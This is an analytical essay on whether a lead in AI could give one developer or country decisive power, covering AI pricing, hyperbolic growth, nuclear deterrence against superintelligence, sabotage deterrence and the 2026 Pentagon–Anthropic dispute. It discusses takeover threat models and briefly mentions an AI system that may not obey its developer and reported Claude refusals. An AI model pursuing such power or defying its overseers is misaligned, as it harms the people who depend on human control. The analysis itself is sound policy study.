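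People can disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper because token prices have collapsed while some companies are alarmed by their bills. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports a consultant's account of a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. A large bill doesn't prove that each task has become more expensive, because the client may have run more tasks. Token prices are also incomplete evidence, because they don't show how many tokens a task takes. To know how much of the gain customers keep, we would need to track the price of comparable finished work over time.

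Spending data give less support to the view that competition will solve the problem by itself. On Vercel, a platform that routes requests to different models, open models processed more than half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the money. More than 80% of its revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old.

Customers apparently pay a large premium for the best system but stop soon after a better one appears. Competition therefore limits the leader's share only while leads stay short, as they have so far. A developer with a longer lead could charge more and keep a larger share.

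### Keeping the best system for itself

A developer could also avoid competing on the price of AI services by keeping its best system for its own use. Instead of renting out an AI engineer for slightly more than it costs to run, the developer would use it to design products, trade securities or run factories, and would keep all the earnings.

The usual answer is that this gives up the revenue that pays for chips. Models more than six months old brought in less than 20% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, or at most $3.4 billion, against $10 billion of computing and infrastructure costs. (This exaggerates the loss, because some customers would keep buying the older model if Anthropic offered nothing newer. They would leave as rivals overtook it.)

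Over a year or two, though, the answer is weak, because a developer can live on investors' money. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $107 billion in its share sale and a private placement. It already had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its purchase and lease commitments for the next 12 months are $69.8 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that rate, the money would cover more than three years of commitments without any sales, but this estimate leaves out salaries and other costs.

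A developer's funding wouldn't cover a decade of withholding its best system. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion in total, and investors who paid for fast-growing sales might not put more money into a company whose sales had stopped. So a developer can afford to withhold its best system only if it can quickly turn the system into some other advantage, because it would run out of money if it had to build an industrial empire first.

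### Economies of scale

Many industries already favour large firms, which can spread fixed costs over more sales. But people are hard to coordinate, which is part of what stops one firm from taking over everything. A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might misunderstand or obstruct each other, and a team of 100 has 4,950.

Bostrom expected that an AI project would avoid such waste if all its parts shared one goal. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, takes a similar idea further, arguing that a company whose workers were all AI systems loyal to its chief executive could keep growing past the point where a company of humans would stop. Dai sees no reason why copies of a single AGI shouldn't run the whole economy, if output is the only concern. He thinks some countries might notice this and put all their productive resources under one AGI, which would let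 them outcompete countries that refused.

AI also has its own economy of scale. A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* points out that a developer with twice the computing power can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so each copy gets more done. If the better model made every copy 20% more productive, output would rise 2.4-fold. Epoch AI sets price effects aside here, but they could be large. If the extra output pushed prices down by 60%, the developer would earn slightly less than before.

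Both arguments explain why big AI companies might get bigger, but not why there would be only one. Competitors with similar AI systems can reorganise in the same way. Dai's mechanism favours a particular developer only if its AI systems are much more capable than its competitors'.

### Why size might win after AGI

Under ordinary exponential growth nobody outgrows anybody. If two economies both grow by 3% a year, their ratio never changes. Forethought argues that AGI would break this pattern, because a country could then spend its output on more labour, in the form of chips and robots, and the labour would produce more output. The larger economy would grow faster. In Forethought's simple model, output after t years is

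Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k is a constant. Take two economies that produce 60 and 40 units, with k = 1/600. At first the larger one grows by 10% a year and the smaller by 6.7%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 5 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 9 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 9.9 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

(This is hyperbolic growth, so the equation can hold only for a while.)

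On this model, a small company that has to grow on its own resources falls further behind, because it starts with a tiny fraction of the world's output. Even the United States, with about a quarter of world output, would fall behind the rest of the world if the other countries traded with each other. Forethought concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

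Forethought thinks the United States might outgrow the rest of the world through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. (If the share starts at 25%, an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's brings it to 73%. The share itself can't rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

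A leader that stopped trading would lose access to goods it cannot make, such as the machines that print advanced chips. Forethought replies that a temporary loss, even a threefold fall in output, might look acceptable if output soon doubled every year or faster. The leader could also stop trading gradually, or threaten to stop in order to get better terms.

The objection Forethought takes most seriously is that countries behind the frontier can copy the leader. American AI companies would compete to sell cognitive labour to whoever had factories and workers, and most factories and workers are abroad. An American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build robots, and the next generation of robots would then start out in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that American companies badly wanted to make.

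A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thinks copying will get much harder once no human researchers are left to leak secrets. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That may be right about research secrets, but buyers can still take robots and chips apart to learn how to copy them.

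A coalition may also hesitate because its members fear being outgrown by one another. If 51 people out of 100 can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or a strong national government could overcome this fear.

### The race to build physical capital

A company could more easily than a country refuse trades that help its rivals. Forethought sketches how a company might use this advantage. It would first get a monopoly on frontier AI, for instance by automating AI research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. Before the monopoly ended, it would have to own more productive equipment and buildings than everyone else combined.

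The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of such capital, so the company can't simply buy a majority. It would have to build capital that reproduces itself. Forethought generously assumes that the company starts with $1 trillion, more than nine times what Anthropic raised in its share sale and private placement, and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the capital doubled every month, the company would have $512 trillion by then. If it doubled once a year, the 400-fold increase needed to match the rest of the world would take almost nine years.

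Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, try to estimate the actual doubling time. They expect physical production to go through three stages once AI is good enough:

- AI directs human workers, for example through phones that watch what they do and give advice. Better workers, better-run firms and office staff moving into manual jobs might raise output about tenfold.
- Robots replace the human workers, and factories full of robots build more robots. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. With abundant AI labour and present physical technology, the next might take about one.
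- Machines on a very small scale do the building. Fruit flies have brains and their populations can double in days, so in principle complicated machines could too.

They also expect growth to speed up as robots get cheaper. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. If the first doubling takes a year, a 400-fold increase would take between two and seven years, even if the rest of the world did not grow.

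That is very fast by historical standards but far too slow for a company with a nine-month monopoly. Forethought thinks the monthly doublings that a company would need right after AGI are unlikely. It later added that a software intelligence explosion might happen first, and that AI at that level could develop fast-replicating machines much sooner, which would improve the company's chances. Both pieces are tentative, and Davidson and Hadshar call theirs a rough research note.

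The first stage also favours whoever has many workers and factories, but AI companies have few of either. In Forethought's podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race.

### Suppliers and shareholders

Until a developer can make its own chips and electricity, others can slow it down or charge it more. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic depends on chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and on computing infrastructure from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom. Anthropic tells investors that the large cloud companies, which also sell AI models, could favour their own products, and that political tensions or public opposition to data centres could limit its access to electricity and water. New data centres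 also need land, usually near a strong power line.

Developers pay more for computing capacity when they need it quickly. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss largely to $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones. At tenfold annual growth, every purchase would be urgent. If computing kept taking about 60% of revenue, two years of such growth would raise Anthropic's bill from $40 billion a year to $4 trillion, and the owners of chip factories and power stations could charge very high prices. More efficient software would reduce the bill, but it would reduce rivals' bills too.

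Much of the wealth also ends up with outsiders. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each hold Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion worth in the private placement. These companies profit from Anthropic's growth as both owners and suppliers. Forethought says in its note on world government that the leader's power depends partly on how far it can take an intelligence explosion without help from third parties, but on present evidence a developer needs a lot of that help.

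### A few owners

Even if one company would struggle to outgrow the world, the gains from AI could still go to only a few. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, warns of this in his July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory. Computers became a tool for individuals in the 1970s because they got small and cheap. But AI becomes more intelligent by using more computing power, data and electricity, so the best systems keep getting bigger and more expensive. The few parties that can afford them might capture all the economic value the systems produce, and Barak fears that concentrated power could be the "default path".

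His argument requires only that the cost of staying at the frontier rise faster than most competitors can raise money. Three or four companies could then divide the market, and price competition among so few might be much weaker than it is now. The argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a decisive lead.

Barak accepts that intelligence scales with computation, but denies that this determines who benefits. Legislators and institutions can decide how much efficiency to give up for individual autonomy. He also doesn't expect market forces to compel people to hand control to AI, because an economy depends on what people value, and AI will change what they value in ways nobody can predict.

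The 97% fall in price only partly supports his comparison with personal computers. AI at the level of late 2024 has become cheap, as computing did, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it using open-weight models. But a person with last year's model may be unable to compete with a company that has this year's, and most of the money still goes to the newest systems.

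## Whether a lead in AI could defeat nuclear-armed rivals

However rich AI made a developer or its home country, some rivals could still destroy that country's cities with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, yet the United States cannot safely invade it. The political scientist James Fearon uses this example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) to argue that nuclear weapons broke an old link between wealth and conquest. States once needed large armies, and therefore large economies or strong allies, to keep out an invader. Now a poor state can deter an invasion with a modest nuclear force if enough of it would survive an attack.

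Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war, so a weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. If he is right, even explosive economic growth would not let the leader in AI overthrow the North Korean government. It would also need AI that could defeat North Korea's nuclear weapons.

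### The claim that superintelligence beats nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably defeat nuclear-armed rivals. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he starts from the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with what he calls a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He expects billions of automated scientists to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

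At that pace, a lead of two to three years would produce a gap like the one in the Gulf War, but a four-month lead would give only three or four years of progress, about the same as under Amodei's forecast for biology. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive therefore depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which the first superintelligent systems might shut down a rival's military by hacking or threaten its leaders with drones.

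Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner expects that AI could neutralize a nuclear deterrent too. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage nuclear forces from inside the rival's country, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow this down, but he thinks the leader could win without godlike advances and "without taking significant casualties".

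Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy institute, described five problems that AGI poses for national security in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, published as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). The first is that "wonder weapons" could appear suddenly and give the first mover a large advantage. The others are a shift in the global balance of power, amateurs who can make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that themselves threaten security, and general instability.

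Amadori and colleagues collected examples of such weapons from RAND and Aschenbrenner, including defences against nuclear attack, cyberweapons that disable a rival's means of retaliation, coordinated drone swarms, and "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. Fog-of-war machines may instead help the state under attack, since it could use them to hide its missiles from the attacker.

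### What a disarming attack has to achieve

According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the leader taking away a nuclear power's credible threat to retaliate. It also depends on a very fast jump in capability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. Katzke and Futerman assume both conditions for the sake of argument and don't try to show that AI would meet them.

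The threat to retaliate depends on *second-strike capability*, a state's ability to suffer a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for *Foreign Affairs*, describe three ways to defeat it. An attacker can destroy all the weapons before the state can launch them, cut the networks that carry launch orders, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

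If a rival has 200 independently protected warheads and the attacker stops each one with probability p, the chance of stopping them all is p²⁰⁰.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance of stopping all of 50 | Chance of stopping all of 200 | Chance of stopping all of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 61% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If a rival retaliates with 200 warheads, an attacker that stops each one with 99% probability has only about a 13% chance of stopping them all, and on average two get through. At 99.9%, the attacker still has an 18% chance of being hit at least once. To be 99% sure of stopping all 200, it would have to stop each one with a probability of about 99.995%.

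An attacker willing to lose two cities would have better odds. If it had a 99% chance of stopping each warhead, the chance that no more than two would get through is 68%. But Katzke and Futerman doubt that the United States would risk even one major city in a war with China that it expected to win, and Aschenbrenner's version of victory excludes such losses.

An attacker can also stop a high share of warheads by combining several layers of attack and defence, even if no single layer is close to perfect. If it destroys 95% of the warheads on the ground and intercepts 90% of the rest, it stops 99.5% overall, which gives it a 37% chance of stopping all 200.

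If the warheads are not independent, the attacker is much more likely to stop them all, but a failure is much worse. If all 200 need an order from one command system, and the attacker has a 99% chance of silencing it for good, then the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping every warhead, instead of 13%. The average number that get through is still two, but it now comes from a 1% chance that all 200 do.

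Sinking a submarine also destroys all the warheads on it, and Winter-Levy says a submarine may carry as many as 200. If a state relies on four submarines and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of sinking each, the attacker has a 96% chance of sinking them all. In the other 4% of cases, at least one submarine survives, and one may be enough to destroy the attacker's country.

A defender can respond by adding targets. If it doubles its independently protected warheads from 200 to 400, an attacker that stops each with 99.9% probability has its chance of stopping them all fall from 82% to 67%. To get back to 82%, the attacker has to halve its failure rate for each warhead.

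### Submarines and mobile launchers

The hardest part of a disarming strike is finding the weapons that aren't in fixed missile silos. Most strategists regard those on submarines as the least vulnerable to attack. Winter-Levy gives several reasons. The attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, mainly by sound, because seawater blocks radar almost completely. Submarines are also getting quieter while shipping makes the oceans noisier. Nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

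AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite pictures of wakes, and could steer underwater drones to follow them. But Winter-Levy expects that searching even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of drones, most of which can't stay out for long. The defender can also jam or sabotage the sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

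Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is less reassured. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026), he argues that cost has always been the obstacle to finding submarines by satellite, and that AI could make a dense network of radar and laser satellites affordable. He grants that the radar detects wakes only in certain conditions, the lasers need clear weather, and only underwater drones could track a submarine after a satellite found it.

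Pimpale's timetable is a problem for the ring argument. He expects the costs to fall by the mid-2030s, and the United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar network in 2028. A leader that is months ahead in AI can't deploy large numbers of satellites and sea drones before its rivals notice. It would have to keep its lead through years of construction to use this approach.

Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath camouflage nets. Pimpale thinks the same satellites could follow the trucks, and a truck is easy to destroy once the attacker knows where it is. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whom Fearon relies on, doubts that any computer could combine the sensor data well enough, because the defender can always add decoys. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*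 reports that he expects AI to be better at deception than at seeing through it. A defender can also choose a truck's next hiding place at random, for example by tossing a coin in a closed room, and no amount of intelligence will predict the result.

Leaders might not attempt a disarming strike even if the plan would work. The attacker would have to hit submarines, trucks, silos and bombers almost simultaneously, and Fearon points out that nobody can rehearse such an operation. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. During the Cold War, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, so the US Navy was quite good at tracking them for years at a time, but the United States did not use that advantage to attack.

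### Missile defence and the cost of one more missile

Missile defence has long cost more than missile attack. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to build more missiles than the defender can stop. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival has no such AI, the defender gains the advantage.

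That example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, so the rival could still keep up if it was willing to spend as much.

Even a tenfold saving is a lot to expect from automating office work. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending and administration another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. To reach a tenfold saving, AI would also have to cut the cost of building and launching the rockets by roughly 70% to 80%. Pimpale replies that this cost also includes hidden brainwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.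 This is a good point about equipment made in small numbers, but it matters less for a shield of tens of thousands of interceptors, where each one carries only a small share of the design cost.

Rivals can also evade a missile shield. Fearon mentions missiles that change course unpredictably, weapons hidden in advance near their targets, and nuclear torpedoes. Russia has been developing such a torpedo, Poseidon, partly out of concern about American missile defence. A near-perfect shield would therefore have to stop everything that can carry a bomb, including ships and smugglers.

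### Command networks and hacking

An attack on command networks best suits a leader with a short head start, because it needs little construction and could disable many weapons at once. It is also the route where the warheads' chances of being disabled are least independent of one another.

Fearon thinks states could make their nuclear systems very hard to hack. They can keep the systems off outside networks and use printed tables of random codes that no computer can guess. He also expects the effect of such an attack to be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or topple the government before the defender restored contact with its nuclear forces. Goldstein and Salib add, in a commentary for LawAI, that warheads and missiles can run on technology from the 1950s, without any computer for an AI to hack.

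States don't always take this advice. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that AI-enabled systems are becoming more integrated with nuclear command and control, and each new connection may give attackers another way in. Pimpale thinks an attacker probably could not hack early-warning systems outright, but might confuse them or delay a decision. He cites Anthropic's Mythos, a model that has shown how well AI can find software vulnerabilities.

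Hacking is the current AI ability with the clearest military relevance. Testers such as the UK's AI Security Institute study it on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an AI can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. Success on a range is a reason to worry about real networks, but it is poor evidence that an AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, because a simulation may leave out alert defenders, secret equipment and physical separation from the internet. An AI on a range can also fail several times before it succeeds, while an attack meant to disarm a nuclear rival has to succeed everywhere on the first attempt.

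Superintelligence might defeat nuclear-armed rivals by a method nobody has thought of. Fearon compares arguments of this kind to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. He offers no countermeasure if AI can brainwash the officers who guard the codes, but he thinks nuclear weapons would then be a minor worry. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) answers that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. It compares people guessing how superintelligence might disarm them to gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them.

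Nobody can rule out that AI will defeat nuclear deterrence by some unknown method. But that possibility alone gives us no reason to expect that the method will arrive during the few months a leader is ahead, or that the leader will trust it enough to risk nuclear retaliation against its cities.

States without nuclear weapons would have much less protection. Fearon notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, and he thinks whoever first exploits AI on the battlefield might take or hold territory in the same way. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders once more than one state has it, since attackers have to cross open ground under increasingly accurate fire. A leader that could coerce every non-nuclear state would be extraordinarily powerful but would still not have a decisive strategic advantage.

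### The atomic monopoly and the conquistadors

The United States once had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon, the atomic bomb, but it could not dictate to its main rival, the Soviet Union. The monopoly lasted roughly four years, according to TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*. That is about 12 times as long as a four-month lead in AI. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the monopoly still held, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

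One reason is that the United States had few bombs for most of that time, while the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe. Another is that American leaders did not try to destroy the Soviet bomb programme by force, though a more ruthless or more frightened government might have. The case is therefore better evidence that the side that is ahead may not use its advantage than that the advantage would be too small.

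The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is a weak guide to what a long lead in AI would bring. The atomic bomb did not help the United States invent its next weapon, whereas superintelligence could work on all kinds of weapons, and on better AI, at the same time.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, draws a more alarming lesson from the conquistadors, whose modest technical leads were enough for conquest once they had found local allies. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532, just after a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without help from disease, the usual alternative explanation for the conquistadors' success.

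In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs (quoted in Amadori et al.). The military comparison is unconvincing because a nuclear power with surviving submarines could retaliate, while the Aztecs had no way to strike back at Spain.

The comparison works much better as a warning about politics. Nuclear weapons deter foreign armies, but they are nearly useless against a country's own citizens. A leader in AI could help a faction inside a rival state take power by supplying money, intelligence or weapons, without having to locate the state's nuclear submarines. The new government would control the deterrent and might not want to use it. This plan would require a divided rival and allies who stayed loyal after they won, and superior AI would not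 guarantee either condition.

### Sabotage before the gap opens

Rivals who expect to lose their deterrent have a reason to act while they still have it. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China and Russia would rationally see an American project as a threat to their survival. The two countries might attack data centres and chip factories with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping the war would stay limited. They would hold back only if they did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race themselves.

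*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a response to this danger called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They could make this threat without being certain that AI can defeat nuclear weapons. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, which defends the idea, calls defeating them "a high bar" but suggests several technologies that might clear it.

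Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examine a very similar arrangement in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). They think it is stable only if states can monitor each other's projects and reliably damage them. Each project must therefore be secure enough to keep its models from terrorists but open enough for foreign governments to spy on it and sabotage it. States may be able to monitor and damage projects while training needs many thousands of chips in large buildings, but they could lose these abilities if training methods change.

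A critique published by AI Frontiers calls this an "observability problem" because a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM assumes. A fast intelligence explosion makes the problem worse, since a rival has to notice that it has begun, decide what to do and carry out the sabotage before the leader is out of reach. Two years may be enough time, but if the explosion takes two months and happens in software, on chips that were already running, the rival may learn about it too late. Once several states are close to the threshold, each also has to watch all the others.

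Rendall and colleagues doubt that governments would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a project, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so an open attack on either country's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they also point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba. They think a preventive attack would be most likely if a rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

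Nuclear deterrence therefore protects the leader as well as its rivals. While deterrence works, rivals can't openly bomb the leader's data centres without risking retaliation, so they are more likely to choose covert methods. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, stresses that cyberattacks, factory sabotage and assassinations can be hard to trace, which weakens any threat to punish them. Even if covert attacks only delay the leader's project, a four-month delay would cancel a four-month lead.

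Mueller also argues that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A state that expects to lose its deterrent might attack whether or not it is right. It could also build more missiles or give itself less time to check whether a warning is real, and Pimpale expects such reactions long before anyone can carry out a disarming strike.

### How a leader could reassure its rivals

A leader could try to lower the risk of attack by promising not to use its power to threaten other states' survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines this option, mostly from the point of view of the United States. Rivals fear that the leader would use a decisive advantage to end their existence as independent countries, which the paper calls *trampling*.

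Promises are easy to make, so Patell and Guest look for ways to make one believable. A leader can make breaking its word harmful to itself, for example through a public commitment that puts its reputation at stake. It can also offer what they call foreclosure guarantees, steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible even if the leader later wanted to do it. One of their ideas is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that governs how an AI system behaves. Their more speculative ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

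Two problems make ordinary signals weak here. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A country that could dominate the world would no longer depend on the goodwill of others, so losing its reputation might do it very little harm. An aggressive government could therefore make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them once it had the advantage. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Today's government may be sincere, but voters can replace it, and its members may change their minds when domination becomes possible.

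Patell and Guest think it would be very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Real rivals are less certain, which makes reassurance easier. Suppose a rival puts the chance that AI can defeat its deterrent at 50%, the chance that the United States would get there first at 50%, and the chance that the United States would then trample others at 50%. The overall risk to the rival is 12.5%. If American assurances reduce the last figure to 20%, the overall risk falls to 5%, which might be low enough to make war look like the worse option.

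Restraint also doesn't have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in two years has to believe American promises only for those two years. Patell and Guest point out that the United States has limited itself for similar reasons before. At times during the Cold War, it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

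## Who would hold the power: the developer, its government or the system

People who compare AGI to the ring usually assume that any overwhelming power AGI gives would go to its developer, which in practice means a chief executive and perhaps a board. But a company operates inside a state with police and courts, its staff can refuse orders or leave, and the AI system itself may not obey. Any of these could take the power away from the chief executive, or at least hinder its use.

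### What a government can do to a developer

A government can control a developer without having better AI. It can cancel contracts, block exports, prosecute executives or send officers into a data centre. The American government can also use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other work.

Nationalisation is legally harder. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do this without authority from Congress. A Congress that believed the ring argument might well grant the authority. Timing is a bigger problem, because officials have to realise what a developer has before the developer can use it against them. (A foreign state that considers sabotage faces the same difficulty.)

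### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested some of these powers. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's terms allowed the Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

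The department's position has a democratic argument behind it, since voters can remove a government that fights badly or illegally but not a software supplier. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, complaining that the military depended on one provider that wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) recounts that the department also feared people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a mission.

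Anthropic accepted that the Department of War makes military decisions. But Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that present AI is too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with nobody involved. He thought such weapons might one day be critical for defence, and offered to help make them reliable. On surveillance, he objected that the law is out of date. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine those records into a picture of anyone's life.

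On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused, and pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even if it was unrelated to the military.

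The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its agreement with the department. That agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about 0.15% of the company's present annual revenue. Reason lists Nvidia, Amazon and Google among the companies that would have had to cut ties with Anthropic, which runs on computing power from the latter two. This suggests that a government can threaten a developer's supply of chips without physically intervening at a data centre.

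Anthropic challenged the government under two laws, and the courts reached opposite results. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for public criticism, and that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before they took effect. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The court also noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, which it thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

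On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law covers suppliers whose restrictions might limit what the department needs to do, even if they mean no harm, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. It also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation. Steptoe reports that the judges relied partly on evidence that Claude had refused questions from some researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

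Some of that evidence is open to dispute. In his statement, Amodei denied that Anthropic ever objected to a particular military operation. The California court described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own contracts, but an injunction stops it from imposing the wider boycott. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive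 in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

### Who needed whom

Anthropic had no real veto, because the department could buy from another company. Hegseth told Anthropic he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI made its own deal. Altman said OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines, but its contract allows "all lawful purposes". In Reason's interpretation, the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons apply only where existing law or department policy already requires human control.

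The department had limited power over Anthropic for a similar reason. The company had other customers, and it sold shares to the public in November while the designation was still in force.

If a developer with a wide lead refused to supply its system, the government would have to bargain because it could not get an equivalent anywhere else. But the government would also have a much stronger reason to use compulsion. Michael was already complaining about dependence on one provider when that provider had close competitors. The more a system resembled the ring, the less likely a government would be to leave it in private hands. This is consistent with Forethought's judgement that a private company is the least likely kind of winner.

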